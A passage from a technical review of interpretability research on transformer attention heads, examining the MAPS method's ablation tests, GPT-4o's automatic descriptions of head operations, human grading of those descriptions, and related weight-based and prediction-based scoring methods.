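Elhelo and Geva did not match their random heads by layer. The heads that MAPS finds are mostly in the middle and upper layers, while the random ones could come from any layer, so the two sets may differ in more than their relation scores. Matching by layer made little difference in Huang's experiment, but it involved five heads, not 75 or 150.

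### When removing the heads changes nothing

In two cases in the table, the model did at least as well without the relation heads. Llama-3.1 70B kept its accuracy of 0.98 on pronouns after losing 154 heads, and Llama-3.1 8B translated into Spanish slightly better after losing 54. The simplest explanation is that these models can do these tasks by other means, whatever the heads' tables contain.

Accuracy is also insensitive near its maximum. Huang points out that a model can become much less confident in the right answer while still ranking it first, and prefers to measure the probability of the answer. Accuracy also can't fall much when it starts near zero. The only control task for past tense in Pythia 12B started at an accuracy of 0.03, so it could hardly have shown any damage. For pronouns there may be another explanation. The prompt contains the examples "she", "he", "they" and "it",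 so the model might pick the right one without the heads that map nouns to pronouns. But these examples aren't always enough, because Pythia 12B received the same prompt and its accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.46.

Models can also compensate for missing heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small chooses a name to complete a sentence. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and John then gives a drink to someone, the missing name should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads that attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. When they switched off all three, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%, because "backup name mover" heads that had contributed little before copied the name instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network,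 causes this, but they did not test it. This compensation is a good reason to remove many heads together, as Elhelo and Geva did.

### A group of heads and a single label

When heads are removed together, the result applies only to the group. For capitals in Pythia 12B, 75 heads had been removed when accuracy reached zero, but only 31 heads in that model pass the 15% threshold. The procedure includes any head with a score above zero, and in Pythia a head can qualify with a single capital among its top ten tokens. If ten of the 75 heads supplied the capitals and the other 65 were irrelevant, accuracy would still fall to zero. The test supports the claim that heads near the top of the ranking matter for capitals, but it can't justify the label "maps countries to capitals" for any particular head.

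Wang and colleagues show how to test a single head even when other heads compensate for its removal. For each head in their account of GPT-2 small, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal that head's effect. For instance, removing a backup head may have a visible effect once the name movers are gone. Removing each head this way changed the result by at least 1% of the model's original preference for the right name. The method requires a separate search for each head, which is hard to do for a whole model.

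Zeroing is also hard to interpret because it removes a head's average output as well as the part that varies from prompt to prompt. Mean ablation removes only the variation. In a head that maps countries to capitals, the average might carry the information that the answer is a city, and the variation might carry which city. The model may name the wrong city if it loses only the variation, but may stop naming cities if it also loses the average. Accuracy drops to zero in both cases, but only the loss of the variation is specific to that mapping.

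Wang and colleagues found that zeroing head outputs gave noisy results, so they replaced the outputs with averages from similar sentences. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, uses zeroing but treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the test is complete removal. The MAPS results can reasonably be read the same way, though comparing with random heads partly controls for the general disruption that zeroing causes.

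### Heads that researchers had already found

Earlier studies had identified particular heads by running models, so their results can be used to check MAPS on individual heads. Besides the three name movers, Wang and colleagues had found two negative name movers, which lower the score of the names they attend to, and eight backup heads. MAPS classified all three name movers as copying names and both negative ones as suppressing them. It also recovered six of the eight backup heads, missing one backup name mover and one backup negative name mover.

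The agreement on the main heads is partly due to similar methods. Wang and colleagues first found these heads by their effect on the running model, but then used a calculation much like the one in MAPS to confirm that they copy names. They took the vector at each name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's value-output matrix and by U, and checked whether the name was among the top five tokens. The name movers passed for over 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so MAPS was very likely to identify them too. The backups are a harder test, because Wang and colleagues chose them by their effect after the name movers were removed, and found that their behaviour was quite varied.

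MAPS also labelled 15 heads in GPT-2 small as name copiers, though the earlier study had not. These labels could be wrong, or the heads could copy names but have played no part in the one task that Wang and colleagues examined. Elhelo and Geva restricted each head's attention to the name and found a correlation of 0.94 between the heads' relation scores and live scores. The heads therefore seem to copy names when they attend to them, although how much they attend to them varies with the prompt.

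The comparison for capitals is more independent. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) ran GPT-2 medium on "The capital of France is" and the same sentence with other countries. They used path patching, replacing a head's output in one sentence with its output in another and measuring how much the final scores changed. Seven heads stood out as attending to the country and promoting its capital. MAPS found all seven from the weights, along with 15 others.

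Merullo and colleagues also found that these heads get their information mainly from the vector at the country, which depends heavily on the early MLPs, especially the first. This supports passing the embeddings through the first MLP before building the table, as MAPS does. It also complicates labelling them as capital heads, because if the MLP has already added information about Paris to the vector at "France", a head that merely copies what it reads would promote "Paris" too. Four of the seven capital heads did copy names or colours in the other tasks that Merullo and colleagues studied.

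Leaving W_VO out of the calculation would show how many capitals already appear among the top tokens without it. The random-matrix control doesn't test this. The first MLP can't explain every high score, because the table for Llama-3.1 70B leaves it out and one head still scores 0.87 for capitals. Similar embeddings for "France" and "Paris" could still contribute to that score.

Merullo and colleagues had described *mover heads* in GPT-2 medium, which copy names and colours. MAPS also gave all of these heads the name-copying label. Elhelo and Geva left five heads out of this count because the earlier study showed them as movers in a diagram but, as far as they could find, didn't explain why. The comparison is therefore a good test of whether MAPS finds heads with well-documented roles. It is less informative about false alarms, because nobody had examined most of the additional heads that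 MAPS labelled.

### From a score to a description

In all of these experiments, people chose the relation, collected the word pairs and, for the ablation test, wrote prompts with known answers. An explainer model's reply includes no such pairs or prompts. When GPT-4o describes a head as replacing a period of time with the next longer one, someone would still have to write word pairs to compute a relation score and prompts to test the model without the head. Two people might choose different ones.

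The explainer matters most for heads that fit none of the 20 relations, such as the 950 in GPT-2 xl, but the tests provide the least evidence about them. Testing on well-studied heads instead is not ideal, because an explainer that receives a head's index might give the right name without using the table. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GPT-5 lists name movers of GPT-2 small by layer and number.

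## How a language model names a head's main operations

To explain an attention head with MAPS, Elhelo and Geva give GPT-4o a list of words and ask what rule produces it. The prompt doesn't name the subject model or give the layer or head number, so GPT-4o can't simply recall what earlier papers found about that head, but the list is also its only evidence.

### From the weights to the prompt

The first step is to rank all tokens by saliency ratio and keep the top 30. For each of these tokens, the second step takes the five highest entries in its row of the mapping table. The result is 30 lines in this form:

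weeks: months, month, summer, season, year

The third step is to put the lines into a prompt and ask for the pattern.

Thirty tokens are about 0.06% of GPT-2's vocabulary, and they are the extreme cases. How well they represent the head depends on how far they stand out from the rest. Elhelo and Geva measured the skewness of the saliency ratios, or how strongly a head favours a few tokens. In both GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, the skewness rises in the early layers, drops sharply and then levels off. So in most later layers, much of a head's effect may be on tokens outside the thirty given to GPT-4o.

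The lines show only the tokens that the head promotes, so the pipeline can't detect suppression. The saliency ratio doesn't help, because reversing every sign in W_VO reverses the order of each row of the table but leaves the ratios unchanged. If a head suppresses capitals, countries could be among its 30 salient tokens while the capitals are at the bottom of the rows, which aren't included in what GPT-4o is given. Elhelo and Geva mention that one could extend the pipeline to cover suppression. This would probably be worthwhile, since 20% to 36% of the heads that matched any of the paper's 20 listed relations suppressed at least one.

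The prompt describes the format and instructs GPT-4o to give a short, simple description of the inputs and of the function that produces the mappings. It includes two hints about what to look for: a theme shared by inputs ("water", "ice" and "freeze" are all related to water) and an operation (mapping "fire" to "f" takes a word to its first letter). GPT-4o should give the clearest patterns, or write only "Unclear" if it finds none.

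The language model has to reply in JSON, a structured text format, with three fields: "Reasoning", "Input strings" and "Observed pattern". It is sensible to separate the inputs from the pattern, because the theme of the inputs doesn't determine what the head does with them. A head whose salient tokens are all countries might promote their capitals, their languages or the countries themselves.

GPT-4o sometimes wrote a sentence explaining that it saw no pattern, instead of the single word it should have written. Elhelo and Geva therefore counted every reply containing the string "clear" as finding no pattern. They regard the resulting number of heads without a pattern as an upper bound, since the rule also discards some replies that do describe one, such as those that mention a "clear pattern" or "nuclear physics".

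The prompt also allows "Unclear" in the field for the inputs. If a head capitalises all kinds of words, GPT-4o could correctly write that the inputs are unclear and the operation is capitalisation, but the rule would still count the head as having no pattern. This error would mostly affect heads with very general operations, because their inputs are the least likely to share a theme.

For some heads, GPT-4o stopped partway through its reply. Elhelo and Geva suspect that the lists contained strings that GPT-4o treats as special tokens. They fixed this by asking again with a different random seed.

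### A head for periods of time

Head 11 in layer 16 of Pythia 6.9B, written 16.11, is one of the heads for which Elhelo and Geva print both the mappings and GPT-4o's reply. They show eleven of its 30 lines, including these four:

| Salient token | Top five outputs |
|---|---|
| weeks | months, month, summer, season, year |
| months | year, Year, Year, Year, yearly |
| years | decade, decades, aging, century, life |
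| overnight | month, week, weeks, acci, months |

The repetitions come from tokens that look the same in print but differ in, for example, whether they start with a space.

GPT-4o described the inputs as time periods such as weeks, months and years. It described the operation as linking them to "related or hierarchical time concepts", often by extending them to longer periods, as from weeks to months. The description captures the most important feature of the lines, the direction from shorter to longer periods. It leaves out the outputs that aren't units of time, such as "aging", "life" and the fragment "acci", although the word "often" allows for exceptions.

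"Longer" is also a better name than "next longer", because the head promotes "month" above "week" for "overnight". Elhelo and Geva's own summary of the operation also skips the week, listing day to month, month to year and year to decade.

The description of the head as extending time periods is more general than the evidence for it. Ten of the eleven printed inputs are forms of "week", "month" or "year" that differ only in whether they are plural, are capitalized or start with a space. If the other 19 lines are similar, the 30 tokens contain only a handful of different words. A reader of the description would expect "hour" to lead to "day", but the printed lines don't show what the head does with "hour" or "century".

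### A head for years in history

The description of head 15.3 in the same model is harder to assess. Elhelo and Geva print 12 of its lines, of which these are six:

| Salient token | Top five outputs |
|---|---|
| FDR | 1943, 1942, 1941, 1938, 1936 |
| Confederate | 1863, 1864, 1861, 1862, 1870 |
| oslov | 1968, 1970, 1960, 1964, 1965 |
| taire | 1840, 1850, 1800, Pruss, 1830 |
| lantern | 1870, 1880, 1930, Depression, railroad |
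| 1861 | 1861, 1863, 1860, 1864, 1870 |

According to GPT-4o, the inputs are full or partial names of historical figures, and years and terms related to historical events. The mappings connect each input to years or terms "relevant to their historical significance". GPT-4o evidently recognised fragments such as "osevelt" and "afka" as parts of names, which would be hard with a fixed list of word pairs.

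The description suits Franklin D. Roosevelt and the Confederacy. It also suits "oslov" if that comes from "Czechoslovakia", which Soviet-led troops invaded in 1968. But "taire" probably comes from "Voltaire", and its four years are all between 1800 and 1850, after Voltaire's death in 1778. The description doesn't cover "Lantern", which is neither a person nor a historical event.

The head could also be described as linking a word to the decades in which texts containing it are usually set. This description fits "lantern" as well as "FDR" and "Confederate", though it fits "taire" no better than GPT-4o's does. It also gives a prediction for words like "telegraph" or "gramophone", which GPT-4o's description doesn't clearly do. Looking up more rows of the table could help decide between the two descriptions. The pipeline has no such step. GPT-4o sees 30 lines, replies once and never has to apply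 its description to a new word.

### The survey of two models

Elhelo and Geva ran the pipeline on all 1,200 heads of GPT-2 xl and all 1,024 heads of Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them, or roughly 1,380 heads. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early layers and the last ones.

For the early layers, Elhelo and Geva suggest the same reason as for the listed relations, that these heads do work that can't be expressed in the vocabulary. This can't easily explain the drop in the last layers, because their output goes almost directly to the unembedding. The problem there may be the input, since the vectors these heads read have been through nearly the whole model and a token's embedding may be a poor substitute for them.

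Only about a fifth of the heads in GPT-2 xl had matched any of the 20 listed relations, compared with the 62% that received a description in the open-ended survey. The two figures use different standards, however. A head matches a relation only if it reaches the 15% threshold, but it counts in the survey if GPT-4o's reply describes something and doesn't contain "clear". The 62% therefore includes any wrong descriptions, and Elhelo and Geva asked human judges how many were right.

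They compared the 20 relations with random matrices but report no such comparison for the naming step. It would be useful, because the annotators working with Bolukbasi and colleagues often saw patterns in random directions. Salient tokens are also likely to share a theme whatever the matrix. If two tokens have similar embeddings, any matrix will stretch them by similar factors, so "week", "weeks" and "Week" will tend to enter the top 30 together. Their outputs will be similar for the same reason, though a random matrix would be very unlikely to turn weeks into months. Running the pipeline on random matrices would show how often GPT-4o describes a pattern when the only regularity comes from similar embeddings.

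Elhelo and Geva also looked at 107 heads with identified patterns and sorted them by type.

| Type of operation | Share of the 107 heads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 38% | day → month |
| Algorithmic | 36% | water → Water |
| Linguistic | 26% | inhib → inhibition |

The semantic and algorithmic categories differ by about two heads, so their ranking means little. The main result is that all three types are common. Some heads are also hard to classify. The example given of a linguistic operation is completing "inhib" to "inhibition" and "resil" to "resilience", and both pairs appear in the lines for head 16.1 of Pythia 6.9B. But that head also maps "salvage" to "saving" and "assistance" to "response", where the inputs are already whole words. Its inputs mostly concern protection, resistance and help, so "semantic" would also have been a reasonable label.

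Elhelo and Geva first posted these results in December 2024 and revised the paper in June 2025. The figures are for GPT-4o with one prompt and don't measure how well the explainer models of 2026 would do. A newer model might find patterns that GPT-4o missed, or more often report that a list has none, and these changes would move the 62% in opposite directions. Newer models can also work without a prepared list of words, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when Kundu gave it the weights.

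### Why the outputs alone are not enough

Elhelo and Geva weren't the first to give a language model words derived from weights. They cite Millidge and Black (2022), who had used singular vectors. Any matrix can be split into a sum of simple parts:

W_VO = s₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + s₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction the head reads from, the matching v is the direction it writes to, and s is a positive number for the strength of the connection. The u vectors are at right angles to each other, as are the v vectors. In GPT-2, a head has at most 64 such parts. Multiplying a v by the unembedding gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a person or a model can look for a theme among the highest-scoring tokens.

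Millidge and Black read such lists for the heads of GPT-2 medium and often found a clear theme. In one head in layer 22, for example, a single direction had words about fire at one end and about ice at the other. Random matrices gave lists with no visible theme.

They also labelled 960 MLP directions by hand, which took about six hours. To cover more models, they used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2. They counted a direction as interpretable only if GPT-3's answer to a second prompt also confirmed that the label fitted the words. The share of interpretable directions often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in later ones. GPT-3 labelled only MLP directions, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the 62% for heads.

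The replies depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. When too many examples were lists with a theme, GPT-3 invented themes for lists that had none, and when too many were lists without a theme, it labelled every list meaningless. Millidge and Black settled on mostly examples without a theme, to counteract GPT-3's bias towards finding one. The MAPS prompt, by contrast, has two hints about patterns and no example of a list without a pattern. GPT-4o is a much later model and may be less sensitive to the examples, but Elhelo and Geva don't report trying other prompts.

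Elhelo and Geva object that this approach ignores the mapping from inputs to outputs. An invented example with three heads shows why that matters:

| Head | Operation | Input → output |
|---|---|---|
| A | Extends a period of time | week → month, month → year, year → decade |
| B | Copies | month → month, year → year, decade → decade |
| C | Recalls an associated unit of time | calendar → month, birthday → year, history → decade |

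All three heads write "month", "year" and "decade". An explainer given only these outputs would describe each head as writing units of time, which is true but doesn't identify any head's operation. The pairs clearly show how the operations differ.

It would not be enough to add the words that match u, the direction the head reads from. For a token with embedding e, one part of the sum contributes

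s (e · u) vᵀ

Only the number e · u depends on the token. Its sign determines whether the part ranks words in a fixed order or the reverse, and its size determines how strongly the part promotes them. If "France" and "Egypt" both have a positive product with u, a part that ranks "Paris" above "Cairo" for "France" also does so for "Egypt". To match each country with its own capital, a head must combine several parts. Each row of the mapping table contains their sum, so MAPS can show a pairing that no single direction can express.

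Another weakness of naming singular vectors is that they are not always unique. If two parts have equal strength, rotating their directions together gives a different but equally valid split of the same matrix, so the word lists may change even though the head has not. If the strengths are nearly equal, small changes in the weights can change the split a lot. However, the full set of parts reproduces W_VO exactly, whereas the 30 rows in a MAPS prompt leave out nearly all of the vocabulary.

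### Other ways to describe the same weights

Two papers from 2026 still use singular vectors. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies them to MLPs, and *From Weights to Concepts*, by Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, applies them to the attention heads of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. Gentile and colleagues argue that looking up the nearest words can give an incomplete description even of a single direction. If a direction stands for a red apple and the available concepts include only "red" and "apple", the nearest match may be either one, so the description leaves out the other.

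Their method therefore describes each direction as a weighted mixture of a few concepts from a large pool. It adds one concept at a time, favoring those that explain the part of the direction not yet explained and that fit with the concepts already chosen. For one direction in layer 23, the mixture includes "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds". No language model writes the description, so it can't include made-up concepts. But as with a list of 20 relations, the method can only find what someone has put in the pool.

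In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) return to automatic descriptions of language models, with Llama 3.2-1B as their main example. They treat singular vectors as features that a head reads from the residual stream, and describe them with an existing automatic technique. They also include the query-key matrix, which MAPS leaves out. They argue that information passes between two tokens only if the tokens match a pair of directions in that matrix and the source token also matches a direction that the value-output matrix reads from. This can help show when a head acts. But unlike a list of outputs, a description of what a head reads doesn't show what it writes. A head that responds to countries might write their capitals or their languages.

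A table can also pair features instead of tokens. *attention feature tables in gemma 2 residual streams* looks in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for connections between features found by sparse autoencoders. These are separately trained networks that break a model's internal vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4o had already written a description of each feature, so the table can be read without running the model. The connections were often at least somewhat meaningful, and those through the value-output matrix were generally easier to interpret than those through the query-key matrix. Such a table could represent operations that no pair of words can express, which might help with early layers. However, an error in GPT-4o's description of a feature would carry over to every head that reads or writes that feature.

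## How people judged the names

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, but some of those patterns might not be in the lists it read. To check, Elhelo and Geva took a random sample of 138 heads from Pythia 6.9B and 134 from GPT-2 xl, about 12% of the two models' heads. They asked five graduate students, all fluent in English, to read the lists for these heads and compare what they saw with GPT-4o's replies.

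### What the students had to decide

For each head, a student received the same 30 lines as GPT-4o, along with GPT-4o's description. The student had to look for patterns in the lines, then say whether GPT-4o had correctly identified the presence or absence of one. If the student saw a pattern and GPT-4o had described one, the student also graded the description. For every head with a visible pattern, the student classified the pattern as semantic, language, general or unnatural.

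A pattern had to appear in at least 20 of the 30 lines and involve the outputs. Either the step from input to output had to be clear, as when a head maps words to their first letters, or the outputs had to be closely related to each other, as when they are all numbers. A theme among the input words alone did not count, which is sensible because tokens with similar embeddings tend to become salient together whatever the head does with them.

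Accepting related outputs is more lenient. A head that extends periods of time and one that only copies them would both pass, because both write units of time. Elhelo and Geva had criticised Millidge and Black for ignoring how inputs map to outputs, yet a head could pass this test on its outputs alone. The "unnatural" category was for mappings with no function a person would recognise, so some heads with an "observable pattern" may have no operation that anyone could name.

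The grades for descriptions ran from "correct and accurate" to "poor". In between came "correct but inaccurate", for a description that is right overall but too general or too specific, and "partially correct", for one that includes errors. "Poor" meant that the description missed the pattern completely. Head 22.13 of Pythia 6.9B, one of the examples that Elhelo and Geva print, shows why the middle grades matter. These are five of its lines:

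| Salient token | Top five outputs |
|---|---|
| periodontal | dental, Dental, dentist, dent, periodontal |
| retinal | eye, ophthal, retinal, ocular, eyes |
| psori | skin, Skin, skin, dermat, skins |
| ACL | knee, knees, thigh, Hip, ankle |
| scalp | brain, Brain, brain, brains, scalp |

GPT-4o wrote that the head mainly links medical and anatomical terms to "related medical terminology, such as conditions, associated body parts, or broader medical categories". This is true but loose, since the lines support the more exact description that the head maps a medical term to the part of the body it concerns. A reader could use the exact description to guess that "hepatitis" gives "liver", but GPT-4o's description would help very little. Elhelo and Geva don't give a grade for this head, though "correct but inaccurate" seems about right.

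The instructions also told students to ignore any speculation in a description about a mapping's purpose. Students couldn't confirm or refute such speculation from the lines, so ignoring it was a fair way to judge GPT-4o. But it stays in the description, where a later reader may mistake it for a finding.

### How often GPT-4o was right

In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the errors, it described a pattern that the student could not see. When a pattern was visible, GPT-4o described one 95% of the time, and the students graded fewer than 2% of those descriptions as poor.

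These percentages give a rough count of the heads in each group. An error rate of 20% means about 54 errors among the 272 heads. About 47 of these errors (87%) were invented patterns, and the other 7 were missed ones. If the 7 missed patterns are 5% of all the visible ones, about 141 heads had a visible pattern, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 134 of them. The other 131 heads had no visible pattern. GPT-4o described one anyway for 47 of them and described none for the remaining 84.

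| | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student saw a pattern | 134 | 7 | 141 |
| Student saw none | 47 | 84 | 131 |
| Total | 181 | 91 | 272 |

The counts in this table are calculated from rounded percentages and assume one verdict per head. By these counts, 47 of the 181 patterns GPT-4o reported (26%) were false alarms, which means it reported a pattern for 47 of the 131 heads without a visible one (36%). Allowing for rounding, the first share could be 24% to 28% and the second 33% to 41%. Sampling error adds about six percentage points either way to the 26%.

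The 95% figure applies to heads already known to have a pattern. Someone reading a description of a new head doesn't know whether the head has one, so the false-alarm share of 26% is more useful to them. It means that about one description in four has no visible pattern behind it.

The figure for poor descriptions has the same limitation. The students graded a description only if they also saw a pattern, so the 47 false alarms were never graded. Counting those 47 as poor would raise the share of poor descriptions from under 2% to about 27%.

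Elhelo and Geva call GPT-4o's errors hallucinations, but some of the false alarms may be real patterns that didn't meet the criteria given to the students. They asked GPT-4o for the clearest patterns without telling it that a pattern must cover 20 lines or involve the outputs. Suppose 12 lines map words to their plurals and the other 18 have nothing in common. GPT-4o could correctly report the plurals, but a student following the instructions would still have to answer that there is no pattern. The published percentages don't separate partial patterns like this from patterns that GPT-4o made up.

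### What remains of the 62%

If the students' verdicts hold for the whole survey, about 74% of GPT-4o's roughly 1,380 descriptions refer to a pattern that people can see, and the other 360 or so are false alarms. Heads with a visible pattern would then make up about 46% of all the heads in the two models. The count of heads without a pattern could be too high or too low, because the filter on the string "clear" raises it and the false alarms lower it.

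According to the published abstract, people judged the pipeline's descriptions plausible for most heads. For about 49% of the sampled heads, GPT-4o described a pattern that a student also saw. Rounding could put the share anywhere between 44% and 54%, so "about half" would be safer than "most". The 80% figure is higher because it also counts heads for which GPT-4o correctly found nothing to describe.

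The share of false alarms probably also differs between layers. The students saw fewer patterns in the lower layers, and more of those patterns were unnatural or inaccurately described. Suppose that in every layer GPT-4o detects 95% of visible patterns and invents one for 36% of the heads that have none. About 9% of its descriptions would then be false alarms in a layer where 80% of heads have a visible pattern, compared with 60% in a layer where only 20% do. The real rates probably vary between layers, but the example shows why a description of an early head is more doubtful than one of a head in the middle of the model.

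### How much the verdicts can be trusted

The students saw GPT-4o's description while they were judging the lines. The instructions told them to look for patterns first, but nothing stopped them from reading the description before they had finished. Once someone has read that a list is about historical figures, a line such as "lantern: 1870, 1880, 1930, Depression, railroad" starts to look historical. A reply of "Unclear" could make a student stop looking sooner. In both cases, the student would agree with GPT-4o more often than an independent reader would, so 80% may be too high.

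The students did reject about a quarter of the patterns that GPT-4o reported, but a better design would have recorded each student's verdict on the lines before revealing the description. Elhelo and Geva could also have paired some lists with descriptions of other heads. If students had often accepted those too, the descriptions would have been too vague to identify anything.

Elhelo and Geva also do not report how often the students agreed with each other, or how many students judged each head. Without this, it is hard to tell how good GPT-4o's 80% is, though it is much better than the roughly 52% it would have scored by always answering that there was a pattern. If two students agreed on a list only 85% of the time, GPT-4o would be nearly as consistent with a student as another student is, and many of its 54 errors would be borderline cases. If they agreed 98% of the time, most of the errors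 would be real mistakes. The rule about 20 lines makes the task more uniform, but students still had to decide what makes a pattern clear and when outputs are highly related.

A more basic limit is that the students read only the same 30 lines as GPT-4o, from a table with about 50,000 rows, so their agreement can't show that a description holds for the rest of the table. For example, nobody checked whether head 22.13 maps medical terms outside its top 30 to parts of the body, or whether it does something else with words from other fields.

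The students also didn't see the models run. In GPT-2 small, which was not part of this study, head 8.11 has a relation score of 0.88 for copying names, so "copies names" would be a good description of that part of its table. Yet its live score was only 0.23 on the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, compared with 0.92 on a prompt that gave examples of repeated names. A student reading the table could correctly accept the description without knowing that the head often doesn't act this way.

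Elhelo and Geva accurately describe the study as testing whether the descriptions are plausible, not whether they are faithful. A false alarm is already implausible, so there is little reason to test whether it is faithful.

### Remedies for invented patterns

Elhelo and Geva suggest several ways to reduce invented patterns but tested none of them. One is to ask for several answers and use their agreement as a measure of confidence. If GPT-4o is given the lines for head 22.13 ten times and mentions body parts in nine replies, the pattern is probably there. If it gives ten different themes, "Unclear" would be a better answer. The replies have to be compared by meaning, since "maps diseases to organs" and "links illnesses with body parts" describe much the same operation.

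Checking whether repeated answers agree would catch unstable guesses but not consistent mistakes. In Kundu's experiment, Claude gave the same wrong training language in every attempt on the Python and Japanese models. Agreement between its answers would have been misleading there, and its low stated confidence was a better warning.

Another suggestion is to have a strong second model check whether the described pattern matches the lines. The model could count how many lines fit, which would apply the students' rule of 20 lines directly. But it would have the same problem as the students, because it would get the proposed pattern before reading the lines. A vague description such as "related terms" would also pass easily.

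Elhelo and Geva also mention entailment models, which estimate whether one text supports another. Here the lines would be the supporting text and the description the claim. If the entailment model was trained on ordinary prose, someone would first have to turn the lines into sentences, such as "the head maps 'retinal' to 'eye'". A simpler check could measure how similar the words in the lines are. This might work for a head that writes only numbers, but high similarity could reflect a shared theme among the inputs and outputs rather than an operation.

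They also cite classifiers that look for signs of hallucination in the internal vectors of the model that wrote the answer. Outside researchers can't access these vectors for GPT-4o, so this remedy would require an open explainer model.

An easier change would be to add the students' rules and some examples of lists without a pattern to the prompt. GPT-3 was sensitive to the examples that Millidge and Black gave it, which suggests that this change could reduce false alarms but could also make the explainer miss real patterns.

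To reduce false alarms to 10% of reported patterns, a filter would have to remove about 32 of the 47 false alarms, even if it kept all 134 correct reports. If it also removed some correct reports, it would have to remove more false alarms.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that uses agreement among explainers to find bad explanations of features from sparse autoencoders. Three explainers describe each feature, and three measures score the descriptions. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people label the same material and their agreement is used when no correct answer is available. Kim and colleagues warn that the explainers may agree because they share biases, so they added the measures. But the measures also rely on language models, and Kim and colleagues consider it fragile to have such models both write and assess the explanations without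 human oversight.

In DECODE, an expert labels features that the system recommends, and a classifier learns from those labels and classifies the remaining features. Kim and colleagues tried this on 16,384 features with three experts. The labels separate failures of the explainer, such as missing a shared topic, from failures of the feature itself, such as responding to examples with nothing in common. The system doesn't correct the explanations, because Kim and colleagues consider that outside the scope of their work.

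GPT-4o made about 54 errors in the sample, and a better explainer or a good filter might prevent many of them. But about 131 of the 272 heads had no visible pattern in their 30 lines, so even an explainer that always agreed with the students would describe a pattern for only about 141 heads, or 52%. To describe more, researchers would have to change the lines that the explainer reads.

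## Scoring a description by what it predicts

The students and GPT-4o read the same 30 lines, so their agreement couldn't show that a description holds for anything else. Researchers can check this with a prediction test, in which they give a judge, usually another language model, the description of a part and ask which texts activate that part. They then compare the answers with what the part does when the model runs. A description should help the judge if it fits the part, but not if it only sounds sensible.

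### From simulated activations to yes-or-no questions

Bills and colleagues used a test of this kind to score GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. A language model received a description and a text, and estimated how active the neuron would be at each token. The score was the correlation between these estimates and the neuron's real activations.

Suppose a neuron's activations on "They drove to Paris" are 0, 0, 1 and 9. Given the description "names of cities", the judge might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10, which has a correlation of 0.99 with the real values. Given "verbs of movement", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, for a correlation of −0.38. This method is called simulation scoring.

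Simulation scoring takes a lot of compute because it needs a number for every token (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. In detection scoring, the judge reads a set of texts and decides which contain a token that activates the part. In a variant called fuzzing, each text has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether those are the tokens that activate the part.

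A common way to score the answers is F1, which combines two shares. Suppose 8 of 28 texts activate a part, and the judge picks 9 texts, of which 6 are right. Its precision is 6/9, or 0.67, and its recall is 6/8, or 0.75. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

A judge that rejected all 28 texts would be right about 20 of them, but its F1 would be zero because it found none of the 8 it should have accepted. A score of zero can therefore come from a wrong description or from a judge that rejects every text even when the description is right.

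### Splitting a head into directions

A neuron has one activation per token, so it is easy to tell which texts activate it. A head has no such number, because its attention depends on two tokens and its output is a vector. Cho and colleagues therefore split the head's matrices into singular vectors and treat each one as a separate part with its own activation.

Singular vectors split the query-key matrix in the same way as the value-output matrix:

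W_QK = λ₁ q₁ k₁ᵀ + λ₂ q₂ k₂ᵀ + …

Let x be the vector at the token that attends and y the vector at the token it might attend to. Apart from a constant factor, the attention score before softmax is

λ₁ (x · q₁)(k₁ · y) + λ₂ (x · q₂)(k₂ · y) + …

Suppose λ₂ is 5, the vector at "pumpkin" measures 2 along q₂, and the vector at "Halloween" measures 3 along k₂. The second term then adds 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 to the score for attending from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". If the vector at "Tuesday" measures 0 along k₂, the term adds nothing to the score for attending to it, however strongly "pumpkin" matches q₂. Cho and colleagues compare each pair of directions to a key and a lock.

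The signs also have to match. Two negative measurements multiply to a positive number, so a token pointing along −q₂ attends more to tokens pointing along −k₂. Each direction therefore has two ends, which may represent quite different things and need separate descriptions.

For the value-output matrix, Cho and colleagues call each direction the head reads v and the matching direction it writes o. When the head attends to "Halloween", the component of that token's vector along each v determines how much the head writes along the matching o.

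There is some earlier evidence that these directions correspond to something in the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) cites *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) for the finding that singular vectors of query-key matrices often align with meaningful features in the residual stream.

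### Descriptions for every head of one model

Cho and colleagues took the three strongest singular vectors of each of four kinds (q, k, v and o) for all 512 heads of Llama 3.2-1B. Counting both ends of each vector gives 2 × 512 × 3 × 4 = 12,288 directions. For each direction, they searched five million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of texts, for the places where the residual stream points most strongly that way. An explainer wrote a description from the 16 strongest examples. A judge then used the description to sort 28 texts, 8 that activate the direction and 20 random ones that do not.

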